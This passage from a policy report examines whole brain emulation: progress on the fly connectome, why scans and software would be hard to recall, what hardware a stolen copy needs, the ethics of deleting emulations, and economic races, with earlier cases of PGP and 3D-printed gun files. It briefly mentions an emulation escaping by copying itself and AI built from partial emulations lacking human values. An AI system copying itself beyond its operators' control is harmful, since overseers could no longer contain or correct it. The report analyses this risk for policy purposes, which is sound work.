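Emulation of fruit flies is further along. In 2024 a team at Berkeley modeled the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fly's brain, fed signals for sugar into the taste neurons, and got activity that matched real flies reasonably well. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it would not interfere with feeding. In March 2026 Andregg, the head of Eon Systems, reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a fly model in a simulated body in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The model used the wiring, the number of connections, whether each neuron excites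 or inhibits others, and a simple equation for when neurons fire, but no rule for learning. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, responded that the field needs agreed definitions and tests before anyone claims success.

On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body.

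Mammals are much harder. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

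Stanford scientists are planning a "digital twin" of the human brain and will spend five years collecting data to train it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or useful. If it only learns to predict recordings, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

Schons optimistically guesses that a human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. AI could bring the date forward, but Schons doubts that it would speed up every step, because much of the work is slow chemistry on real tissue. For example, neurons grown in a dish for experiments take one to three months to mature.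 Even with AI that made no mistakes, the work would probably take about a year.

He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, combining data from many brains, without any one person's memories.

### Scans, software and know-how

A developer could lose control of a scan, the software that runs scans, or the knowledge of how to make them. Some of these would be harder to recall than others.

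Raw images of a human brain would be easy to keep in one place because they would take so long to send. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that they would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 trillion gigabytes. Sending that much over a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second would take about 5,000 years. The best compression they describe would reduce that to about 40 years.

The emulation itself would be far smaller, because it needs only what the images reveal about each neuron and connection. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion connections, which at 16 to 32 bytes each would take up about 3 to 5 petabytes (3 to 5 million gigabytes). The same internet connection could send that in three to five days, and it would fit on 100 to 170 of the larger hard drives on sale today. A government's hackers, or an insider with access to the building, could probably steal it. But at typical cloud prices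 of around $20 per terabyte a month, storing one copy would cost about $1 million a year. Few people would keep a copy out of curiosity, so investigators would have fewer places to look than for a leaked film.

The software would be much smaller than the scan and easier to spread. A program that can run one person's scan could probably run another's with modest changes, because most of the differences between two people probably lie in how their neurons are wired, while the neurons themselves follow similar rules. Releasing the software could therefore let people run scans that others had made years earlier and stored as unusable. A stolen scan would be useless until somebody wrote the software, and then the theft would become dangerous.

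Know-how is the hardest to recall, and researchers in this field are deliberately publishing it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) offers all of the project's data, figures and code under a license that lets anyone reuse them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. An agreement among so few people is imaginable today, but it could not recall what they have already published.

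However, scanning a brain takes more than know-how. Even with faster versions of today's light microscopes, scanning one human brain in a year might take about 16,000 of them and more than a thousand workers. A government could notice a factory of that size, so it might be able to limit new scans by controlling the equipment. Such controls would not help with scans that already existed.

The fly connectome shows how quickly people put such data to use. Two days after its publication, a graduate student at Georgia Tech showed the connectome steering a fly in the video game *Minecraft*, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Within two weeks, other people had virtual flies playing *Doom*, parking cars and pretending to trade on financial markets. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect were not what they seemed. For example, the fly that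 played the music game *Beat Saber* had been trained on one song and made little use of what it saw. The demonstrations were harmless, but Janelia could not have recalled the data after that first weekend even if it had wanted to.

### A fictional case

The fullest depiction of a released human brain scan is "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia article from the future. The title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén, taken from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, that engineers used for decades as a standard test picture for image software.

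In the story, researchers scan a consenting neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo in 2031 and produce the first human brain image that runs reliably. Over the next 18 years, laboratories make more than 80 copies, each with permission from him or from an organization he sets up to manage his rights. It later emerges that other people have been sharing the image without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how people use it. It becomes the most widely copied brain image in the world. Acevedo calls being uploaded the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. By the time of the article, the copies have lived about 152 billion years in total, much of it doing menial work, and operators get the best results by telling each new copy that the year is 2033.

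In the story, illicit copies appear after years of careful, licensed sharing among laboratories. Fiction is not evidence of what would happen, but this first step is believable. Suppose a court had ruled for Acevedo and ordered 80 laboratories to delete the image. If each had an independent 95% chance of deleting every backup, the chance that all of them succeeded would be less than 2%.

The story also depends on emulation becoming easy to store and run. Compression shrinks Acevedo's file nearly 150,000-fold, enough to fit on one hard drive, and computers that can run it become widespread. Without those changes, the thieves could not have used the file.

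### Who could run a stolen copy

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for AI data centers, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3 to 5 petabytes would take about 40,000 to 60,000 of them. Storing some numbers less precisely and dropping the weakest connections might reduce that to between 10,000 and 40,000, although nobody has tested how much of this a mind would tolerate. Schons gives a similar figure of 20,000 chips for a human-scale model with very simple neurons, and warns that the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

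At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 20,000 chips needed to run one person at roughly normal speed would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the world had 40 million H100-class chips, about what the *AI 2027* forecast implied for the end of 2026, together they could run about 2,000 emulations. Even if the file were copied without limit, the supply of chips would limit how many emulations could run at once.

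Many people might be able to steal an early emulation, but only a few governments and large companies could run it at full speed. A patient thief could keep most of the data on cheaper, slower storage and run the emulation at a small fraction of normal speed. That might be fast enough to study it, but hardly to put it to work. An emulation that tried to escape by copying itself would also find few machines that could run it at full speed.

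Governments could therefore stop most use of an emulation by inspecting large data centers, without finding every copy. But hardware gets cheaper. The number of chips needed would have to halve about 14 times to fall from 20,000 to one (2¹⁴ is 16,384). *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years, while the memory on each chip doubled only about every four. An emulation is limited mainly by memory, so the number of chips it needs may fall at the slower rate.

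| Chips needed, starting from 20,000 | Halvings | Years, if one halving takes 2.1 years | Years, if one halving takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9 | 17 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 30 | 57 |

If a copy needed 100 chips, an ordinary university or a medium-sized company could run one. Better software could shorten these times a lot, as compression does in "Lena". The times would be longer if an accurate emulation turned out to need much more detail about each neuron.

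The table also assumes that the first emulation runs on hardware like today's. If it arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic guess, hardware will have improved for another 22 years. The number of chips needed would then have fallen from 20,000 to about 440 at the slower rate and about 14 at the faster one. The chokepoint would be mostly gone before the first emulation existed. It would be strongest if emulation came early, perhaps because AI sped up the research.

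Even if governments controlled the computers needed to run an emulation, they would only delay its use. A copy that somebody hid in the first year would still work thirty years later if they kept replacing the drives. Governments would therefore have to find every copy before computers became cheap, or go on controlling computers afterward.

### When recall means deleting somebody

Recalling an emulation could harm the emulation itself, unlike recalling a gas or a faulty car. If an emulation is a person, deleting it against its will looks like killing, and deleting a thousand copies that have each lived separate lives for a year looks like killing a thousand people. Even the original person's wishes might not settle the matter. Acevedo wants all of his copies deleted, but a copy that had made friends and found work it liked could reasonably object that he no longer had the right to delete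 it.

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes that people assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, because mistreating a being that can suffer is worse than being kind to one that can't. He also points out that anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or copy an emulation without leaving a trace. On this view, the copies that most need rescuing are those held by people who would ignore a recall.

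Bostrom and Carl Shulman think that minds can exist on many kinds of hardware, including computers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), they recommend that developers permanently store enough information about their most advanced AI systems for people to reconstruct them later and give them better lives. Governments could recall emulations in a similar way, by stopping the copies and storing them instead of deleting them, much as they kept some smallpox virus in two laboratories. This would avoid killing anyone outright, but the emulated people would stay switched off for as long as the recall lasted. Somebody could also steal the stored files again, perhaps when they were much cheaper to run.

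Other philosophers and scientists doubt that an emulation would feel anything. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer simulating a brain would no more think than a computer simulating a fire would burn. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch draw on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, to argue in *Consciousness: Here, There and Everywhere?* (2015) that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. A machine built with brain-like circuits might be conscious. If they are right, the same file could be a person on some machines but not on others, so inspectors would need to know what hardware a copy was running on before they could say whether deleting it was wrong.

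Officials would have to act before anyone had settled whether emulations are conscious. If they are not, recall is only a practical problem. But somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that they are should treat deleting a thousand separate copies as comparable to an expected 100 deaths. Deleting them might still be justified to prevent something worse, but it would be difficult to order if officials only suspected that the worse outcome would happen.

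The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the general problem in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023). If people give full rights to AI systems whose moral status is uncertain, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests. If they withhold those rights, they may be committing murder or slavery on a large scale. Schwitzgebel would prefer that nobody build such systems. For emulations, people would have to agree on this before the first one runs.

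Disagreement about whether emulations are people would also make a recall harder to complete. A country that regards them as people might refuse to delete them for the same reason that it refuses to return refugees, and one such country would be enough to keep copies in use. Governments that wanted to delete emulations would therefore have to persuade others that emulations are dangerous and, unlike in arms control, that they are not conscious.

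### What gets out before the first emulation

Some opponents of emulation research think the dangerous release would come much earlier, when researchers have only partial emulations. A complete emulation requires many advances, such as mapping the brain's wiring, modeling each type of neuron and working out how neurons learn. Researchers will achieve some of these years before others. In the meantime, they might have an accurate model of one neuron, or a simulated piece of mouse cortex that learns as the real one does. If such a model contained part of what makes brains intelligent, AI developers could enlarge it, train it and use it to build more powerful AI. The opponents expect that to be dangerous because nothing would guarantee that the resulting AI had human values.

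The opponents argue that a finished human emulation might be safe and even very helpful, since it would think like a person. But in their view, a project that got between 5% and 95% of the way would do more harm than good, and most projects stop somewhere in that range. They also doubt that a project could avoid the problem by copying a brain without understanding it. Researchers will lack data about some parts of the brain and will fill the gaps with machine learning, which makes the model more capable without making it more human. The opponents also doubt that a project big enough to succeed could keep its methods secret for the years it would need.

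Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, partly agrees. He tentatively suspects that most research aimed at a complete human emulation would do harm, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which he argued for in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He thinks the cortex uses a fairly uniform learning method, which small laboratories havech studied for decades in tens of thousands of papers. In his view, a full map would add little to that work, because it shows what an animal has learned rather than how it learns. Byrnes is more interested in the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These consist of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers work out about ten a year. A map could show which groups to study first, and he hopes that understanding them would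 help people build AI that cares about others.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone could get far by copying a brain without understanding it. Simulating every transistor in an old arcade machine takes so much computation that a fast modern computer can't run *Pong* that way in real time. His opponents reply that published maps would still make partial emulations easier to build. They add that research funders have a poor record of telling which projects will help safety and which will mostly help AI companies. Byrnes accepts that researchers should risk speeding up dangerous AI only when the benefit is large, but says that refusing all such risk would rule out almost all work on making AI safe.

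The fly connectome provides some evidence for each side. A complete map of the wiring was not enough to produce a working fly mind, which fits what Byrnes says about maps. But in several of the demonstrations Mineault examined, programmers had filled the gaps by training a flexible program on top of the wiring, or by training the wiring itself, which is the practice Byrnes's opponents worry about. Flies are also a weak test of what mammal brains would reveal, because a fly's abilities depend much more on fixed wiring and less on learning than a mammal's do.

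AI developers have so far taken little from neuroscience. If that continues, partial emulations may add little to what AI can already do. But if developers begin to draw more on neuroscience, an agreement that covers only finished emulations would start too late. An agreement that covered partial emulations would have to restrict research on how neurons learn, which scientists also need in order to understand memory loss and mental illness.

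## Whether brain emulations would weaken or strengthen coordination

Because brain emulations would be both workers and files, a company might be able to copy a good engineer as easily as a spreadsheet. Such copies would change what people earn, how fast economies grow and how far countries can trust each other. Most of these changes would make it harder for governments to agree on restraint, but one might make it much easier to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

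### A few willing copiers

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. She would probably agree if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even if it first had to repay a loan for its computer. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest amount she would accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refused, the few who agreed could fill the market with their copies.

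This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the person willing to work for the least decides for everyone. If one person in a thousand would copy themselves without limit, and companies have emulated 1,000 people, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would do so.

In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage for a job would fall to the cost of running the emulation, plus the cost of training it divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two emulations to compete for the work. If training a tax accountant costs $1 million, for example, each of a million copies has to earn back only one dollar of it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) estimates that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds, almost all wages will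 be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities.

Thomas Malthus expected population growth to keep wages near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

Hanson doesn't see falling wages as a reason to ban copying. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer, and governments could tax the copies to compensate everyone else. He concedes that political systems often fail to find such bargains. But he thinks that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulation until some country allowed it. Even a world government might fail to catch people who made copies in secret.

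Support for an agreement might also come late. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines that at first do only the jobs where they have the biggest advantage. Human wages rise during that period, because the machines make the remaining human work more valuable, and fall only after machines have taken over most jobs. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, since workers would have little reason to object while the technology was still easy to control.

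All of this depends on copies being cheaper than people. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation on today's hardware would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human for the same amount of thinking. If it costs 100 times as much, the cost has to halve almost seven times to match a human's, which would take 14 to 27 years at the rates AI chips have been improving.

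The memo also predicts that AI will match human abilities before anyone emulates a human, and will remain far cheaper. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) likewise thought that emulations, if they ever arrive, will probably do so in the distant future or after human-level AI. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. If AI has taken over most office work by the time emulations arrive, wages may already have fallen.

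### What competition might remove

Emulations on low wages might still enjoy their lives. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a worse possibility, in which competition gradually eliminates the things that make life worth living. In one of its scenarios, people who only work outcompete people who spend time on friendship, art or play. In another, companies take minds apart, keep the useful skills and discard the rest, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but contains nobody who is conscious.

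To see how fast this could happen, suppose that 1% of emulations put all their surplus income into making copies and double in number every month. The other 99% put in half and spend the rest on enjoying themselves, so their numbers grow by 50% a month. The ratio of the first group to the second grows by a third each month (2 ÷ 1.5), so the first group becomes the majority after 16 months. Among humans, with 25 years to a generation, 16 rounds of the same selection would take 400 years.

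Hanson also expects emulations to give up "frills" that don't make them more productive in the long run. But some of what people value is useful at work. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson's 2012 talk, describes companies copying whole teams, so that friends and couples stay together. The talk covers only an early period in which nobody can take a mind apart or combine two minds, so it rules out Bostrom's second scenario by assumption. Hanson and Bostrom are therefore partly describing different stages, and Bostrom's fear becomes more realistic as people learn how brains work.

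How fierce the competition would be is also uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a 2013 study by Eth and colleagues named the culture around emulation, which could be cooperative or competitive, as one of the two most uncertain factors in the technology's future.

A government could slow this selection by taxing the hardest workers and subsidizing everyone else. But if it acted alone, its economy would grow more slowly than its rivals'. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy would work, and that this would take a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) explains that such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a very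 powerful machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if people everywhere enforced it on each other.

### Negotiating while the economy doubles

The world economy doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) attributes this pace largely to a shortage of skilled workers. Factories can build machines quickly, but each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. If factories could also produce workers, by building computers that run emulations, the economy might double every month, every week or even faster.

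Hanson supports this with a historical pattern. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers and about every 1,000 years when they were farmers. The two jumps in growth, to farming and then to industry, are weak evidence for the size of a third. He also estimates a doubling time of a few weeks from how long today's factories would take to produce their own weight in equipment.

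Governments needed 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty on emulations took two years, the world economy would grow by about 10% during the talks at today's rate. If the economy doubled every month instead, it would be almost 17 million times bigger by the end. It would probably run short of energy or materials before then, but even ten doublings would make it a thousand times bigger. In a rough extrapolation in *The Age of Em*, the entire era of emulations lasts only a year or two, so it might end before governments agreed on a treaty.

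Fast growth also puts countries that restrict emulations at a disadvantage. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a country which let emulations work in ways that others prohibited could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might abandon their own rules to keep up, or that country might impose its values on them by force.

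Suppose two countries start out equal, and one allows unlimited copying and doubles its economy every month while the other restricts copying and doubles every two months.

| Months since the start | Size of the permissive country's economy relative to the restrictive one's |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 6 | 8 times |
| 12 | 64 times |
| 24 | 4,096 times |

If the two doubling times were 15 and 30 years instead, the permissive country would be only 5% ahead after two years. With monthly doublings, a permissive country that started with 1% of its rival's output would catch up in just over 13 months.

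The speed at which a country with emulations could grow weakens the threat to stop cooperating with it if it cheats. If other countries took a year to detect the cheating and respond, the cheat could by then be 64 times their size and might not care about losing their cooperation. This would be true even if everyone could delete every emulation whenever they liked, so irreversibility doesn't cause the problem.

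Emulations might be able to negotiate faster too. Hanson expects some of them to run thousands or millions of times faster than people, so an economy doubling every week would seem stable to them. At 1,000 times human speed, two years of talks would take less than 18 hours. But the 2026 memo puts the top speed on current hardware at about five times normal. At that speed the talks would take nearly five months, during which an economy doubling every month would grow 28-fold. Human parliaments would still have to ratify the result at human speed.

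When an audience member asked whether such growth might tear society apart, Hanson replied that people's ability to adapt limits how fast an economy can grow. That is convincing for things growth depends on, such as supply chains and contracts, but less so for treaties, because economies can grow for decades without solving a shared problem, as they have with climate change.

### Copies that would die for each other

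Shulman also describes how copying could make emulations cooperate unusually well. He calls a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims a "superorganism". An employer could save a worker's mind at its freshest, make a new copy for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. Workers who cared about their own survival would object, and in an open market they would lose their jobs to workers who didn't.

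Some people might really not mind being deleted if copies of them survived. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer that the traveler dies. He notes that this is only indirect evidence, because a deleted worker's surviving copies would have split off earlier, while the traveler's new body continues from the moment the old one is destroyed.

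Superorganisms could be dangerous because the threat of retaliation would deter them much less than it deters ordinary people. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would have a strong reason not to attack, but a superorganism could replace its dead once it had built new computers from what it captured. *The Age of Em* is less pessimistic, since emulations who didn't fear death would still fear the destruction war causes.

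Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that shared values are hard to maintain and help coordination less than Shulman expects. In both nature and human organizations, loyalty tends to be weaker in larger groups. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may drift apart. Replacing them all with fresh copies of one original would prevent that but lose what they had learned, since there may be no way to merge two minds. Even if that original were the best all-round worker, it might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

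Hanson also thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree before copying itself that the copy would start with a certain amount of money and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. That would require some acceptance of death, but much less than devotion to a superorganism would. In his view, Shulman has shown at most that organizations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's, which is far from showing that one would take over the world.

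The reply weakens Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would dominate. But someone who accepts death under a contract is still likely to be harder to deter than someone who doesn't, so the danger of war doesn't depend entirely on whether Shulman is right.

### Inspectors who forget

Suppose two countries want to stop developing a dangerous technology, but neither trusts the other. Each could let the other's inspectors in, but the inspectors would see its defenses as well as its laboratories, and nobody can make human inspectors forget what they saw.

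Shulman proposes using emulations as inspectors. Each country would choose someone it trusted, and copies of those people would work in joint teams. They would run inside a program designed to protect them from tampering, with code that anyone could read. Each member could check everything the team saw and heard, and would have a separate way to warn the outside world, so a host that won over one member could not silence the rest. Their messages would be public and too short to contain hidden messages. The program would regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, erasing whatever they had learned about the host's defenses.

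Inspections like these could help prevent an irreversible release. In the earlier example of 20 actors who each have a 1% chance per year of releasing a technology, inspectors who stopped 19 out of every 20 attempts would cut the ten-year risk of a release from 87% to just under 10%.

Hanson's objections matter less here because the inspectors would not need to invent anything, share values with the other side or stay loyal for long. His book *The Age of Em* describes similar methods. Copies of police officers could search private records, report only the crimes they found and then end. Someone with a secret could put a copy of themselves and a copy of the other person into a sealed "safe", let them talk, and allow out only a one-word answer on whether the other person's copy was persuaded.

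Using emulations as inspectors might also become practical before copying had much effect on wages. At $40,000 an hour each, ten emulated inspectors running continuously would cost about $3.5 billion a year. That is several times what the International Atomic Energy Agency spends, but governments could afford it to guard against a technology that might end civilization. Companies would not pay that rate for ordinary work such as accounting, so emulations could help to enforce treaties for a time while still being too expensive to start an economic race.

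The plan's weakest point is probably the computer that the inspectors run on. If the host built or guarded it, the host might find a way to copy the inspectors and interrogate the copies until one of them revealed how to fool the rest. A jointly guarded computer in a third country would be safer for the inspectors, but the host's secrets would have to cross the border to reach it. Even if the code were readable, somebody could hide a flaw in the chips. The plan would not help countries that can't agree on whose hardware to trust.

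### A remedy that might be permanent

Shulman thinks countries could combine many such inspection agreements into a singleton. The same methods would also work for a government that wanted to control its own people. It could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person and assign a copy to watch every resident. It could use these copies to enforce a ban on dangerous weapons, to uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or to create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

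Dictatorships have often ended when a ruler died, a successor changed course or soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. An emulated ruler would not have to die, and the state could reset emulated soldiers to the same saved copy every day, so they would never have time to change their minds.

Bostrom lists other limits on the damage a bad government can do today. Its people can emigrate, more successful countries can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to those countries as models. None of these checks would work under a singleton, because there would be no other countries. A singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever, so founding one could be as irreversible as the technology releases it was meant to prevent.

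The case for waiting therefore also applies to the remedy, a singleton. With the same payoffs as in the earlier option value example, founding one immediately makes sense only if the chance of a bad one is below about 1%. But a year's delay could do far more harm than in that example if the economy doubled twelve times that year, and Shulman thinks a singleton would become infeasible once emulations had spread into space. Faster growth would increase the pressure to accept a world authority before anyone knew how it would behave.

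A singleton with limited powers would reduce the stakes. Bostrom notes that it could be democratic, contain many different societies and enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons. But it would still need enough power to stop anyone from challenging it, and people would have to trust it to keep to its limits. Shulman suggests choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, in the hope that whatever they built would be benevolent.

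### Early or late, open or closed

Delaying emulation could make its arrival more disruptive. Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, adding that the first few people to be emulated would have a bigger advantage over latecomers if hardware was already cheap.

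Suppose an agreement held emulation back for 20 years and then collapsed. If the number of chips needed per emulation halved every four years, the same number of chips could by then run 32 times as many emulations. If it halved every 2.1 years, they could run over 700 times as many. A temporary ban could therefore be worse than none, unless people used the time to prepare. This also gives anyone who wants to go ahead a respectable argument for doing so, which makes a ban harder to maintain.

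Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They consider this prediction weaker. A larger first group would presumably make it harder for copies of a single person to dominate.

They put more weight on computer security. If owners can protect their computing power from theft, emulation looks comparatively safe, since anyone who wants to run more copies has to pay for them. If computing power is easy to steal, a person or government with one emulation could run many copies on other people's machines, which could upset the balance of power between countries. Criminals already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but an early emulation would be harder to hide than mining because it would need so many chips.

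Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that openness makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively expect that the computers can be secured, and they recommend open research and free software. But researchers who keep their code private can still publish it later, while those who publish it can't take it back if computers turn out to be insecure. So even someone who thinks Eckersley and Sandberg are probably right has a reason to withhold the most sensitive parts until it is clearer whether the computers can be secured.

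Any arrangement for coordination might soon have to cope with further change. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, argues that a world with emulations would not be stable. If human researchers can design an AI as capable as people, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulation would lead either to such an AI or to some lasting halt in research. Salamon says the world might finally settle into totalitarianism, extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

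Salamon still thinks emulation would probably improve the odds, because a country in the lead could use it to gain time. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than people, the researchers would experience those four years as 4,000 years in which to work on safety. At the memo's top speed of five times normal, they would have 20 years. The extra time would help only if the country used it for safety rather than to extend its lead. Salamon is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and models of neurons would also speed up brain-like AI.

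### If emulations had an off switch

Some of the problems brain emulations would cause come from copying and speed, and would arise even if recall were easy. If every emulation had a perfect off switch that governments could use whenever they all agreed, wages would still fall while the copies were working, and countries that restricted copying would still fall behind. A government could still staff its police with copies of one person.

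The switch would make the biggest difference to theft and secrecy. Hanson warns that an emulation who lost a single copy to thieves might have millions of illicit copies "tortured into working as slaves". With a switch, governments could end that the day they discovered it. They could also let one country try emulation for a year and stop if it went badly. Even the loss of human values might be reversible, because archived copies of earlier emulations would still have them, but whoever was in charge would have to be willing to revive those copies.

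But governments might soon become unwilling to use the switch. Suppose emulations start by producing 1% as much as the rest of the economy, and their output doubles every month while everything else stays the same. After three months, switching them off would cut world output by about 7%. After five months it would cut output by 24%, roughly what the United States lost in the Great Depression, and after a year by 98%. Many voters would by then be living on investments in the emulation economy and would lose their income too. Within about half a year, no likely coalition would accept the losses from switching emulations off.

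## Published computer files: encryption software, gun designs and AI model weights

The US government has twice tried to stop the spread of files that were already public, first an encryption program and then the design of a plastic gun. Both times it pressured the person behind the file, but other people kept their copies. AI developers now publish model weights, which are far more capable than either file, knowing that they won't be able to take them back.

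### Two attempts at recall

In 1991 the American software engineer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts messages so strongly that even governments would struggle to read them. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and made it a crime to export it without a license. Zimmermann gave PGP to friends, and in June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that people abroad could read. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Zimmermann on 11 January 1996 without bringing charges, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. The investigation had lasted three years, and by then anyone in the world could get PGP online, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

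Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, warned in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end* that exporting encryption software was still illegal. But the export controls did not cover printed books. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version to make a legal copy. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and American firms complained about losing customers to them. President Clinton took most encryption software off the munitions list in late 1996. In 2000 the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government, and in 2021 it dropped the notification requirement for standard types of encryption.

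Encryption has made some criminals and spies harder to catch, but it also protects bank payments and private messages for billions of people. Zimmermann was the kind of lone optimist the unilateralist's curse describes, but most people would probably now say he was right to publish his encryption software.

The Liberator was a 3D-printed pistol that fired a single .380-caliber bullet and used an ordinary nail as its firing pin. Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published its design files on 5 May 2013 through the group Defense Distributed. On 8 May the State Department demanded that he take them down, along with nine files for other gun parts, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Wilson complied, but told *Forbes* that removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard", as Motherboard reported.

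Defense Distributed said that people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days, according to Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun*. Even if the group's figure was too high, a small fraction of that many downloads would have been enough to prevent a recall. The ABA Journal noted that people had already posted copies abroad, where American officials had no control over them.

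The lawsuits have gone on for more than ten years. The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish its gun files, but several states sued to stop this. New Jersey then made it a crime to send printable gun files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's license, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. Federal rules that took effect in 2021 also required a license for posting print-ready gun files online. Defense Distributed has been distributing its files again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license.

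In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's case against New Jersey. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) holds that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. The court found that the company had not given enough detail to show which kind its files were. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about when code counts as speech. According to the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case.

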